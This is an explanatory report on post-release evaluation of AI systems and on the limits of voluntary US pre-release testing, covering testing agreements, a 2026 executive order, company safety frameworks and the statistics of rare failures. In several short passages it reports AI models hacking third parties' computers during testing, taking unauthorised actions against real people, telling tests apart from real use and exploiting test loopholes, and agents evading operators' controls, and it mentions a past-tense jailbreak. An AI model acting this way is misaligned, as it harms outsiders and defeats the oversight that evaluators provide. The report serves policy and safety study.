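# Evaluating AI systems after release, and why voluntary testing before release has been judged insufficient

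## What changes when an AI system is released?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators usually put a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analyse the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a laboratory finds that its new model is very good at hacking, for instance, it may make the model refuse certain tasks for the general public. Most of this testing takes place before release, meaning before a company makes a model or product available to anyone outside it. In the United States, much of it is also done under agreements that no company has to sign. Critics object to both the timing and the lack of obligation, and their objections depend on what happens to an AI system between the laboratory and the person who relies on its answers.

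### From a model to a pharmacy's website

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes AI models from the products, or "systems", that use them. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other software. The report is the work of more than 100 independent experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

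In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a general-purpose language model, and a software firm pays for access to it to build a medicines-advice assistant. The firm writes the standing instructions that go to the model with every question, connects a database of drug interactions, and adds a filter that passes emergencies to a human. A pharmacy chain buys the assistant and offers it to customers on its website. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a safe answer advises her against ibuprofen and refers her to the pharmacist.

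The laboratory is the developer, the company that trains the underlying model. The software firm is the integrator, which builds a product on someone else's model. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, which uses an AI product in its own work or offers it to its customers. There may also be a hosting company between the laboratory and the software firm, often a cloud provider, which runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it, though some developers do their own hosting. These companies form the supply chain, and the affected person is at the end of it. The affected person may not be the one who types the question. For example, a father might ask about a dose for his daughter. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also counts as affected a job applicant who faces discrimination because an employer used AI.

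The international experts divide making such a system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean training data. They then pre-train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. Post-training refines the model, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Integration into a product comes next, then deployment, then monitoring and updates for as long as the product stays in use.

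Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. The pharmacy assistant may not exist at that point. The laboratory can test how its model handles a question about warfarin, but it can't test the software firm's instructions, the interaction database or the filter, because nobody has written or connected them yet. The software firm can test all of these before it sells the assistant, and the pharmacy can try the assistant in a few branches, but neither knows much about how the laboratory trained the model.

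### Five kinds of checking

Several activities go by the name of testing or oversight, and each yields a different sort of knowledge.

| Kind of checking | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | The developer, or an outsider it invites, tests abilities, behaviour or safeguards before release | What the model does under the conditions of the test |
| Monitoring | Someone collects signals from the system in use, such as logs, complaints and incident reports | What people really ask, and early signs of trouble |
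| Continuous evaluation | Someone measures the released system again and again against stated limits, with a set response when it passes one | Whether the system still meets its limits |
| Audit | An independent party compares a company's claims, systems and practices with a standard | Whether the company does what it claims, or what the standard demands |
| Incident reporting | Users or companies report particular harms and near misses to a body that collects them | That a kind of harm occurs, though seldom how often |

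People in the field use "monitoring" and "continuous evaluation" loosely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, defines monitoring as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation. Under that definition, continuous evaluation is part of monitoring, and a trial in a few pharmacy branches already counts as use. A narrower use of the terms is more helpful. A pharmacy chain that keeps logs and reads complaints is monitoring its assistant. It is doing continuous evaluation if its pharmacists also mark a fresh sample of the assistant's answers every week and it has committed to switching the assistant off when dangerous answers pass an agreed number. Medicine offers some support for such a commitment,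 since incident reporting there works best when standard corrective actions go with it, according to Stein and Dunlop.

An audit can give a clear result only if its standard is clear. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false alarms that disadvantaged Black defendants. Relying on the same underlying data, the developer replied that the tool met another definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same thing for every group. For the pharmacy assistant, somebody would have to settle whether "safe" means that it never recommends a harmful combination, or that it does so no more often than a human pharmacist.

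Incident reports alone don't show how often an assistant fails, because they don't include how many conversations it has held. Ten reports of bad advice are alarming if the assistant has held a thousand conversations and much less so if it has held ten million. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about exposure and failures may be lost for good unless companies collect it from the first day of deployment. The software firm's decisions while building the assistant, such as which records to keep, therefore limit what anyone can find out about it later.

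### What changes after release

The first change is in who uses the system. Testers are few and know what they are looking for, while the pharmacy's customers misspell drug names, forget to mention that they are pregnant, and write in Polish. Language alone can affect the quality of the answers, since models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. Some customers will ask about their dog's tablets, a use nobody planned for. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2016 Tay chatbot as a case where unintended uses emerged only after launch, and add that people also change their behaviour in response to what a system tells them.

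The prompt, the text that the model receives, can also change. It includes the customer's question and the software firm's standing instructions. If the firm rewrites its instructions to get shorter answers, the model may leave out the warning about bleeding. Rao and colleagues note that AI output is typically non-deterministic, so a system can behave subtly or even vastly differently under the same input. One good answer about warfarin in a test is therefore weak evidence that the next answer will be good.

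Stein and Dunlop observe that a system's performance may shift when it gains a web browser or a calculator, and that nobody can foresee every consequence of two AI systems interacting. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that a clinical system changes in service through updates to its model, instructions or tools, and through new templates for the records it reads. The mix of patients also changes. In the pharmacy, a flu season or a newly popular weight-loss drug can greatly change the questions the system receives, even if its software stays the same. Drift is the general term for changes over time in a system's behaviour or in how people use it.

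A model update is harder for the pharmacy to follow, because the laboratory makes the decision. It may replace the model underneath the assistant with one that is better on average but worse on blood thinners, and if overall scores hold steady, it has no particular reason to check the model's answers about warfarin. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' study said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before switching them on. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that a product's developers track drift and stability, while the organisations that adopt it check safety in their own workflow or among their own users. It also notes that data held separately by each organisation may limit this work.

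After release, an AI system handles far more conversations than any test can cover, so faults too rare to show up in testing can begin to appear. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. A trial of 1,000 conversations would turn up no dangerous answers about nine times in ten. A company that used the assistant for 50,000 conversations a day would see about five dangerous answers daily, even though the assistant had not become any worse. According to the international experts, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, so even very rare faults in the most popular products reach many people.

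### Risk before release

AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, can cause harm before their release. Developers use models internally for tests, research and their own daily work, sometimes well before any customer has access, and an agent with internet access can affect outsiders during that time. By contrast, a chatbot that can only produce text for a handful of staff is mostly harmless before release.

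In the summer of 2026, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties' computers during testing, Taylor (2026) reports in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, concludes that checks have to take place where and while the work is happening. A test shortly before release may come too late to prevent this sort of harm, and the harm may occur during the test itself. The public and policymakers are also badly placed to judge these risks, because they know particularly little about the systems that companies use only internally.

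### How checking after sale became normal in medicine

Disasters led medicine to start checking drugs after they went on sale. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently linked it to severe limb defects in newborns, and the company withdrew it. Thousands of children had been born with such defects. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it and to report adverse reactions afterwards. Britain opened its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects, in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling national reports in 1968.

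From 1984, the US Food and Drug Administration required medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, and Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990. The European Union's 2017 device regulation requires every manufacturer to have a system for monitoring its devices after sale. In 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, after five years on the market, because a longer trial had shown a raised risk of heart attack and stroke.

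Surveillance of medicines supplements approval before sale, and no country treats it as a replacement. The comparison with AI is imperfect. A tablet's composition stays the same from year to year, but a pharmacy's AI assistant may run on a different model within months, which strengthens the case for repeated checks. Harm from AI can also be harder to detect, because a doctor can recognise a drug's side effect, while a customer who receives plausible bad advice may never know it was bad. Stein and Dunlop, who favour the comparison, warn that surveillance has not worked equally well everywhere, because accident investigation boards sharply cut transport deaths only in high-income countries.

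### Two separate complaints

One complaint about present practice is that pre-release tests are run without the customers, instructions and connected tools a system will have in use. International experts describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. After reviewing the literature and interviewing developers, evaluators and academics, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in 2024 that the tests were useful but insufficient by themselves, and that developers could manipulate them, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

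The other complaint is that testing is optional. On 29 September 2026 executives of six companies signed a White House document in which they voluntarily pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier told Transformer, in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that he did not think the world could rely on voluntary testing alone indefinitely. Even BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for industry, asks in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) what happens when government oversight depends so heavily on companies' willingness to take part. Some governments have begun to write duties into law, and according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of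 countries want mandatory audits.

Critics object that testing is voluntary and that it happens only before release, and these two problems need different remedies. A law requiring every laboratory to test before release would make testing mandatory but would not extend it past release. A pharmacy chain that chose to check its AI assistant every week would be testing at the right time, but it could stop when money ran short unless a regulator or the prospect of paying for a customer's injury kept it testing.

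Early tests are still useful despite both complaints. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. When a laboratory publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the days before release matter more than any that follow, because anyone can then download and run the model, and the laboratory can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them.

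## What does voluntary testing cover, and what can it not compel?

No US federal statute requires developers to hand over a model for testing before release. The government relies on agreements with individual companies, an executive order that invites developers to share their most capable models, and a one-page pledge that six companies signed at the White House. Developers also write their own safety policies. The participating companies vary between arrangements, and nearly all the arrangements cover a narrow set of dangers, mainly hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

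### The testing agreements

A small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the government's testing. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the office announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and renegotiated both agreements to match its own priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the partnerships as ongoing under updated memoranda of understanding, which record the parties' intentions and usually have no legal force.

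On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. Staff from several agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST gave only a total, so outsiders can't tell how many evaluations took place before release or how many led a developer to change anything.

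Developers frequently give evaluators models with reduced safeguards or none, which lets the evaluators measure what the models can do. A released model will normally refuse to write malicious software, and an evaluator who sees only refusals learns something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. According to The Next Web, the centre looks for routes to biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and agent behaviour that people might struggle to control.

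The agreements concern national security, so they give the centre no particular reason to ask whether the model behind the pharmacy assistant gives sound advice about warfarin. The software firm and the pharmacy chain aren't parties to them either.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of organisations, including large technology companies and banks. Within two months, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

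The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. Under another clause, the section cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

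The text ties the 30 days to a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. Release to partners can come much earlier, as it did with Mythos. The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model with alarming virology skills but mediocre hacking skills would not meet the definition.

An earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days' access, while some in the industry had pushed for 14. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's Sean Cooksey called the cut to 30 days a minor win for technology companies and judged the rest of the order substantially unchanged. The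 law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), likewise pointed to the institutions that the order creates, even though it is voluntary in form. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

### A framework that the public can't read

The order left the details to a framework that officials were to design with developers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went through it with officials the next day. As of 10 September, it was still unpublished, according to CBS News.

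Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Sources said it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, covered models are to be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees would have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework applies to internal use, which many earlier proposals for governing AI had ignored.

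Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Test results for a late version are more relevant to customers because it resembles the model they will get. But late submission means that the government may not examine a model until the developer has finished most of its own experiments, and the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during such experiments.

Open models, whose weights anyone may download, are outside the framework, although testing before release matters most for them. Nolan notes that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though those companies had little apparent reason to volunteer. Some American companies that publish weights are unhappy about the exclusion because customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval.

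Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 9 September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the names of the trusted partners.

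### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 gives the companies a larger role and the government a smaller one. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, did not. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes four layers that each company is to have: internal controls, an internal team that checks that they work, an independent external auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The controls are meant to monitor the company's models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep the models from gaining unintended access to computer systems.

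The accord's controls are meant to operate during both training and deployment, so on paper it extends further past release than the June order does, although it covers much the same dangers. Its weakness is enforcement. The signatories hire their own auditors and will meet to set the standards themselves, and according to the text it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

The first dates came on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the later date. Outsiders can check whether a company has announced an auditor, but it is much harder for them to establish whether the auditor saw enough to form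 a judgement. The administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies when the Associated Press looked into the question in November.

In October NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

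### Britain's better-funded tester

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also tests models by agreement with their developers. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In July 2026 the British institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that both had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

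Two months later, the institute's access was in doubt. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would give the institute new models to test, and added that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The reports don't establish a permanent break, but they suggest that a bigger budget can't secure access by itself, since the institute has no legal power to demand a model.

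### The developers' own rules

Much of the testing never involves a government. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic run in-house evaluations before and after release. These include automated tests and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards.

These companies also publish frameworks that set out how they will act on test results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. A framework usually names a few dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for each, and lists the safeguards that a model needs once it crosses one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness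 Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage while still inside the company.

Independent graders have given these documents poor marks. The most detailed assessment came from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management. In late 2025 it scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is answerable for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

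Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept. In aviation, by contrast, regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The researchers also found that companies generally had not specified which abilities would lead them to pause development, and had no systematic way to look for dangers they had not already thought of.

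The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, then asks a panel of outside experts to grade the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. The institute's campaigning is a reason for some caution about its choice of questions.

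Both sets of scores predate the policy changes of 2026. They also depend heavily on what companies put in writing, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly, and good documents could earn a company a higher score than its conduct deserves. The low scores still matter to the argument about voluntary testing, because no one outside the companies requires them to improve their frameworks, and a developer that scores 20% can leave its framework unchanged.

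### Where the voluntary system gives way

The testing centre can't delay a release, order a company to produce documents or compel it to answer questions. The Next Web points out that a developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model could release the model without submitting it to the centre, and any of the five companies could withdraw from its agreement at any time. Developers also decide which models to submit and when. AP reported that even when a company invites private evaluators in, it can limit what they see and dispense with their evaluations.

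The US government has some power to coerce AI developers, including by stopping a release, but only through instruments designed for other purposes. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again, Forlini reported. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Companies deciding whether to decline a voluntary review know about both episodes, but there is no published standard they could meet to avoid such measures.

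This helps to explain why people who otherwise disagree object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" developing in secret. Publishing the framework would partly answer both objections, though the nonprofit would still want binding rules and Thierer would still want fewer rules.

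The centre has also abruptly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It now has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. One director lost the job within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told AP that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

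Its resources are small for the task, though their exact size is unclear. The Next Web put its staff at just under 200 in May, while AP put its funding at $10 million a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, since they would leave only about $50,000 per employee even if it spent nothing on computers. Whichever figure is right, the developers have far more people and know their own models better.

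Commercial competition also makes voluntary commitments harder to keep. A developer that delays a model for extra tests bears the cost alone and may lose customers to rivals in the meantime. Companies acknowledge this pressure in their own policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards, under some conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

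Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace. But the new policy also added regular public reports on risk.

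Anthropic's reasoning may well be correct, but any company could use it to justify weakening a voluntary commitment. A pledge to pause matters most when a model is dangerous and rivals are close behind, and the 2026 revision releases Anthropic from its pledge in those circumstances. Nobody outside the company had to approve the change. Of the objections to voluntary commitments, this one has the most direct evidence behind it, because it concerns a leading developer's central promise and doesn't depend on assuming bad faith.

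### What defenders say

In less than two years, an office with no legal powers secured testing agreements with five of the leading developers, while Congress was still working on bills. A discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on the testing centre and a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which was still before Congress in October, would put oversight under civilian leadership. Some states and foreign governments have moved faster to impose binding duties, but in 2024 and 2025 the federal government's choice was between testing by agreement and not testing at all.

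Cooperation may also produce better tests. AP contrasts AI with cars, which federal researchers crash-test before publishing the results and setting national standards. Unlike a car, an unreleased model with its safeguards removed can't be bought, so evaluators need the developer's engineers to supply that version, explain how to run it and say where it behaves oddly. A company that volunteers might help more than one answering a legal demand with its lawyers present. This is plausible but hard to test, because no government has yet run voluntary and compulsory testing side by side. Banks and drug companies, however, do share sensitive information with regulators under compulsion, and they often cooperate in some depth.

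Flexibility is a stronger argument for voluntary testing. The agencies can change a classified benchmark in weeks, whereas a federal regulation commonly takes a year or more to write and may then face a court challenge. Mythos's hacking ability changed the government's priorities within two months, and at that pace a test written into statute could be obsolete before it took effect. Legislators can partly avoid this by requiring testing by law and letting an agency choose the tests. Defenders of the draft bills would say that critics of regulation tend to attack laws that fix the tests themselves.

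The fear of licensing is also partly justified. A company that needs permission to release can lose months to a slow or hostile official, and large companies can absorb the delay better than small ones. Nolan reports that smaller laboratories already worry that frameworks like the August one will entrench government-approved closed models. Cooksey observed that the June order had not removed the industry's general fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

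Developers volunteer partly to show that legislation is unnecessary, according to The Next Web. If so, the system depends on the threat of legislation, which the administration has disowned. The administration prefers light regulation, and the June order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The more firmly a government promises never to compel testing, the less a company gains by volunteering for a test it expects to fail. Defenders can answer that Congress, the states and foreign governments could still legislate, and that companies also have reputations to protect. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it wants more than to look cooperative.

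Buyers and insurers can also apply pressure. A hospital group or bank that spends millions on an AI product can insist on seeing test results and on a contractual right to audit or to leave. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, when a customer has no evidence that its assistant works safely. This pressure also reaches ordinary products that government testers ignore, like the pharmacy assistant, but it works best for large customers. The software firm that builds the assistant probably accepts the developer's standard terms, and the person asking about ibuprofen doesn't negotiate at all. Insurers may also stop covering AI risks, which would leave them no reason to ask how well anyone has tested for those risks. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies.

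## Why do tests before release miss problems that appear in use?

Compulsory testing before release would not by itself close the evaluation gap between test results and real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for this gap. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, don't measure the ability they claim to measure. A model can use a shortcut to pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test, or it may have seen the questions during training. No one can anticipate every way a general-purpose system might fail. According to the report, reliable testing before release has also become harder since January 2025, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A bigger test set would help with only some of these problems.

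### No test set holds every use

Someone testing the pharmacy assistant will think of warfarin, pregnancy and alcohol, but may not think of the customer who halves his tablets to save money, or the one who asks on behalf of a neighbour without knowing what else the neighbour takes. Small differences in wording matter too. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. A model could have refused the requests in a present-tense test set and still had this weakness.

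Some of these gaps come from neglect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Other gaps would remain however careful the testers were, because a general-purpose model has no finite list of uses to test.

Testers can at least estimate how much they haven't seen. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If 1,000 test conversations turn up 20 kinds of failure that occur only once each, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The method works because species caught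 only once were nearly missed, so their number is a guide to how many were missed.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that lets a developer check the estimate after every test and stop when it is low enough. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Another AI model graded the sessions and found failures, which the researchers sorted into 538 kinds. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

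That much testing gives only a loose guarantee, though the amount needed depends on how finely the grader separates one kind of failure from another. The guarantee also requires the test sessions to have the same mix of tasks as real use, or to differ from it in a known way. Testers have to guess the mix for a product that nobody has used yet.

### Hard questions say little about frequency

Testers often pick questions that are likely to cause trouble, which helps them find faults but gives a poor estimate of how often those faults will occur in use. Suppose the pharmacy assistant fails on 20% of deliberately tricky questions and 0.1% of ordinary ones. If tricky questions make up 1% of what customers ask, about 0.3% of conversations go wrong. If they make up 10%, about 2.1% go wrong, seven times as many, even though the assistant and its test results are the same.

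Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On two measures, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur points out that the real queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may be much closer to what deliberate attackers type. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

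Benchmarks can also overlook a change that matters to users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models further to make them sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. A software firm building a friendlier pharmacy assistant could easily make the same change. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

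### The rule of three

Even a test that perfectly matched real use would miss rare failures, and a short derivation shows how much a clean result leaves open.

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent conversations and finds no failure. Let *p* be the true chance that any one conversation fails. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large *p* could be without making her clean result a surprise. By convention she draws the line where a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

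(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and the upper limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3 failures per 10,000 conversations. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, that limit equals 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show which. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million conversations without a failure, as many as the service handles in three days.

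Kaur calculated how often a test would find nothing at all, given how common the failure really is:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

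AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Either would very probably expose a failure that happens once in 100 conversations but would usually miss one that happens once in 10,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 which showed that it takes very many trials to demonstrate by testing that a failure probability is very small.

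The rule also applies only when the tests are independent, and they often aren't. Testers tend to write a few hundred templates and several variations on each, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 3.4. The 10,000 clean tests then count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit in the example rises from 3,000 failures a day to roughly 10,000. This correction is approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean result less informative.

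Randomness in the models also makes problems harder to catch. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model failed at least occasionally when given the same prompts 100 times each with constant settings. Models with similar scores on a standard benchmark can differ tenfold or more in the number of failures they produce at scale, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026).

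Kaur nevertheless objects to the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. If a harm would occur in 1% of attempts, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. Skilled attackers can also extract far more information per attempt than a fixed list of questions. Kaur gives an example with invented percentages, in which a red team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, one failed campaign by that team gives as much information as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. To use this comparison, a laboratory would have to measure its red team's real success rate on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur says almost none report doing so.

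### The tested version doesn't last

Each new model, tool or set of instructions makes earlier test results less relevant. Less obviously, people also get better at using a model that stays the same. Bengio and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, do better when they can use more computing power per answer, so their effective abilities can rise after development has finished, with no change to their weights. New prompting techniques and better software connected to the model can have a similar effect.

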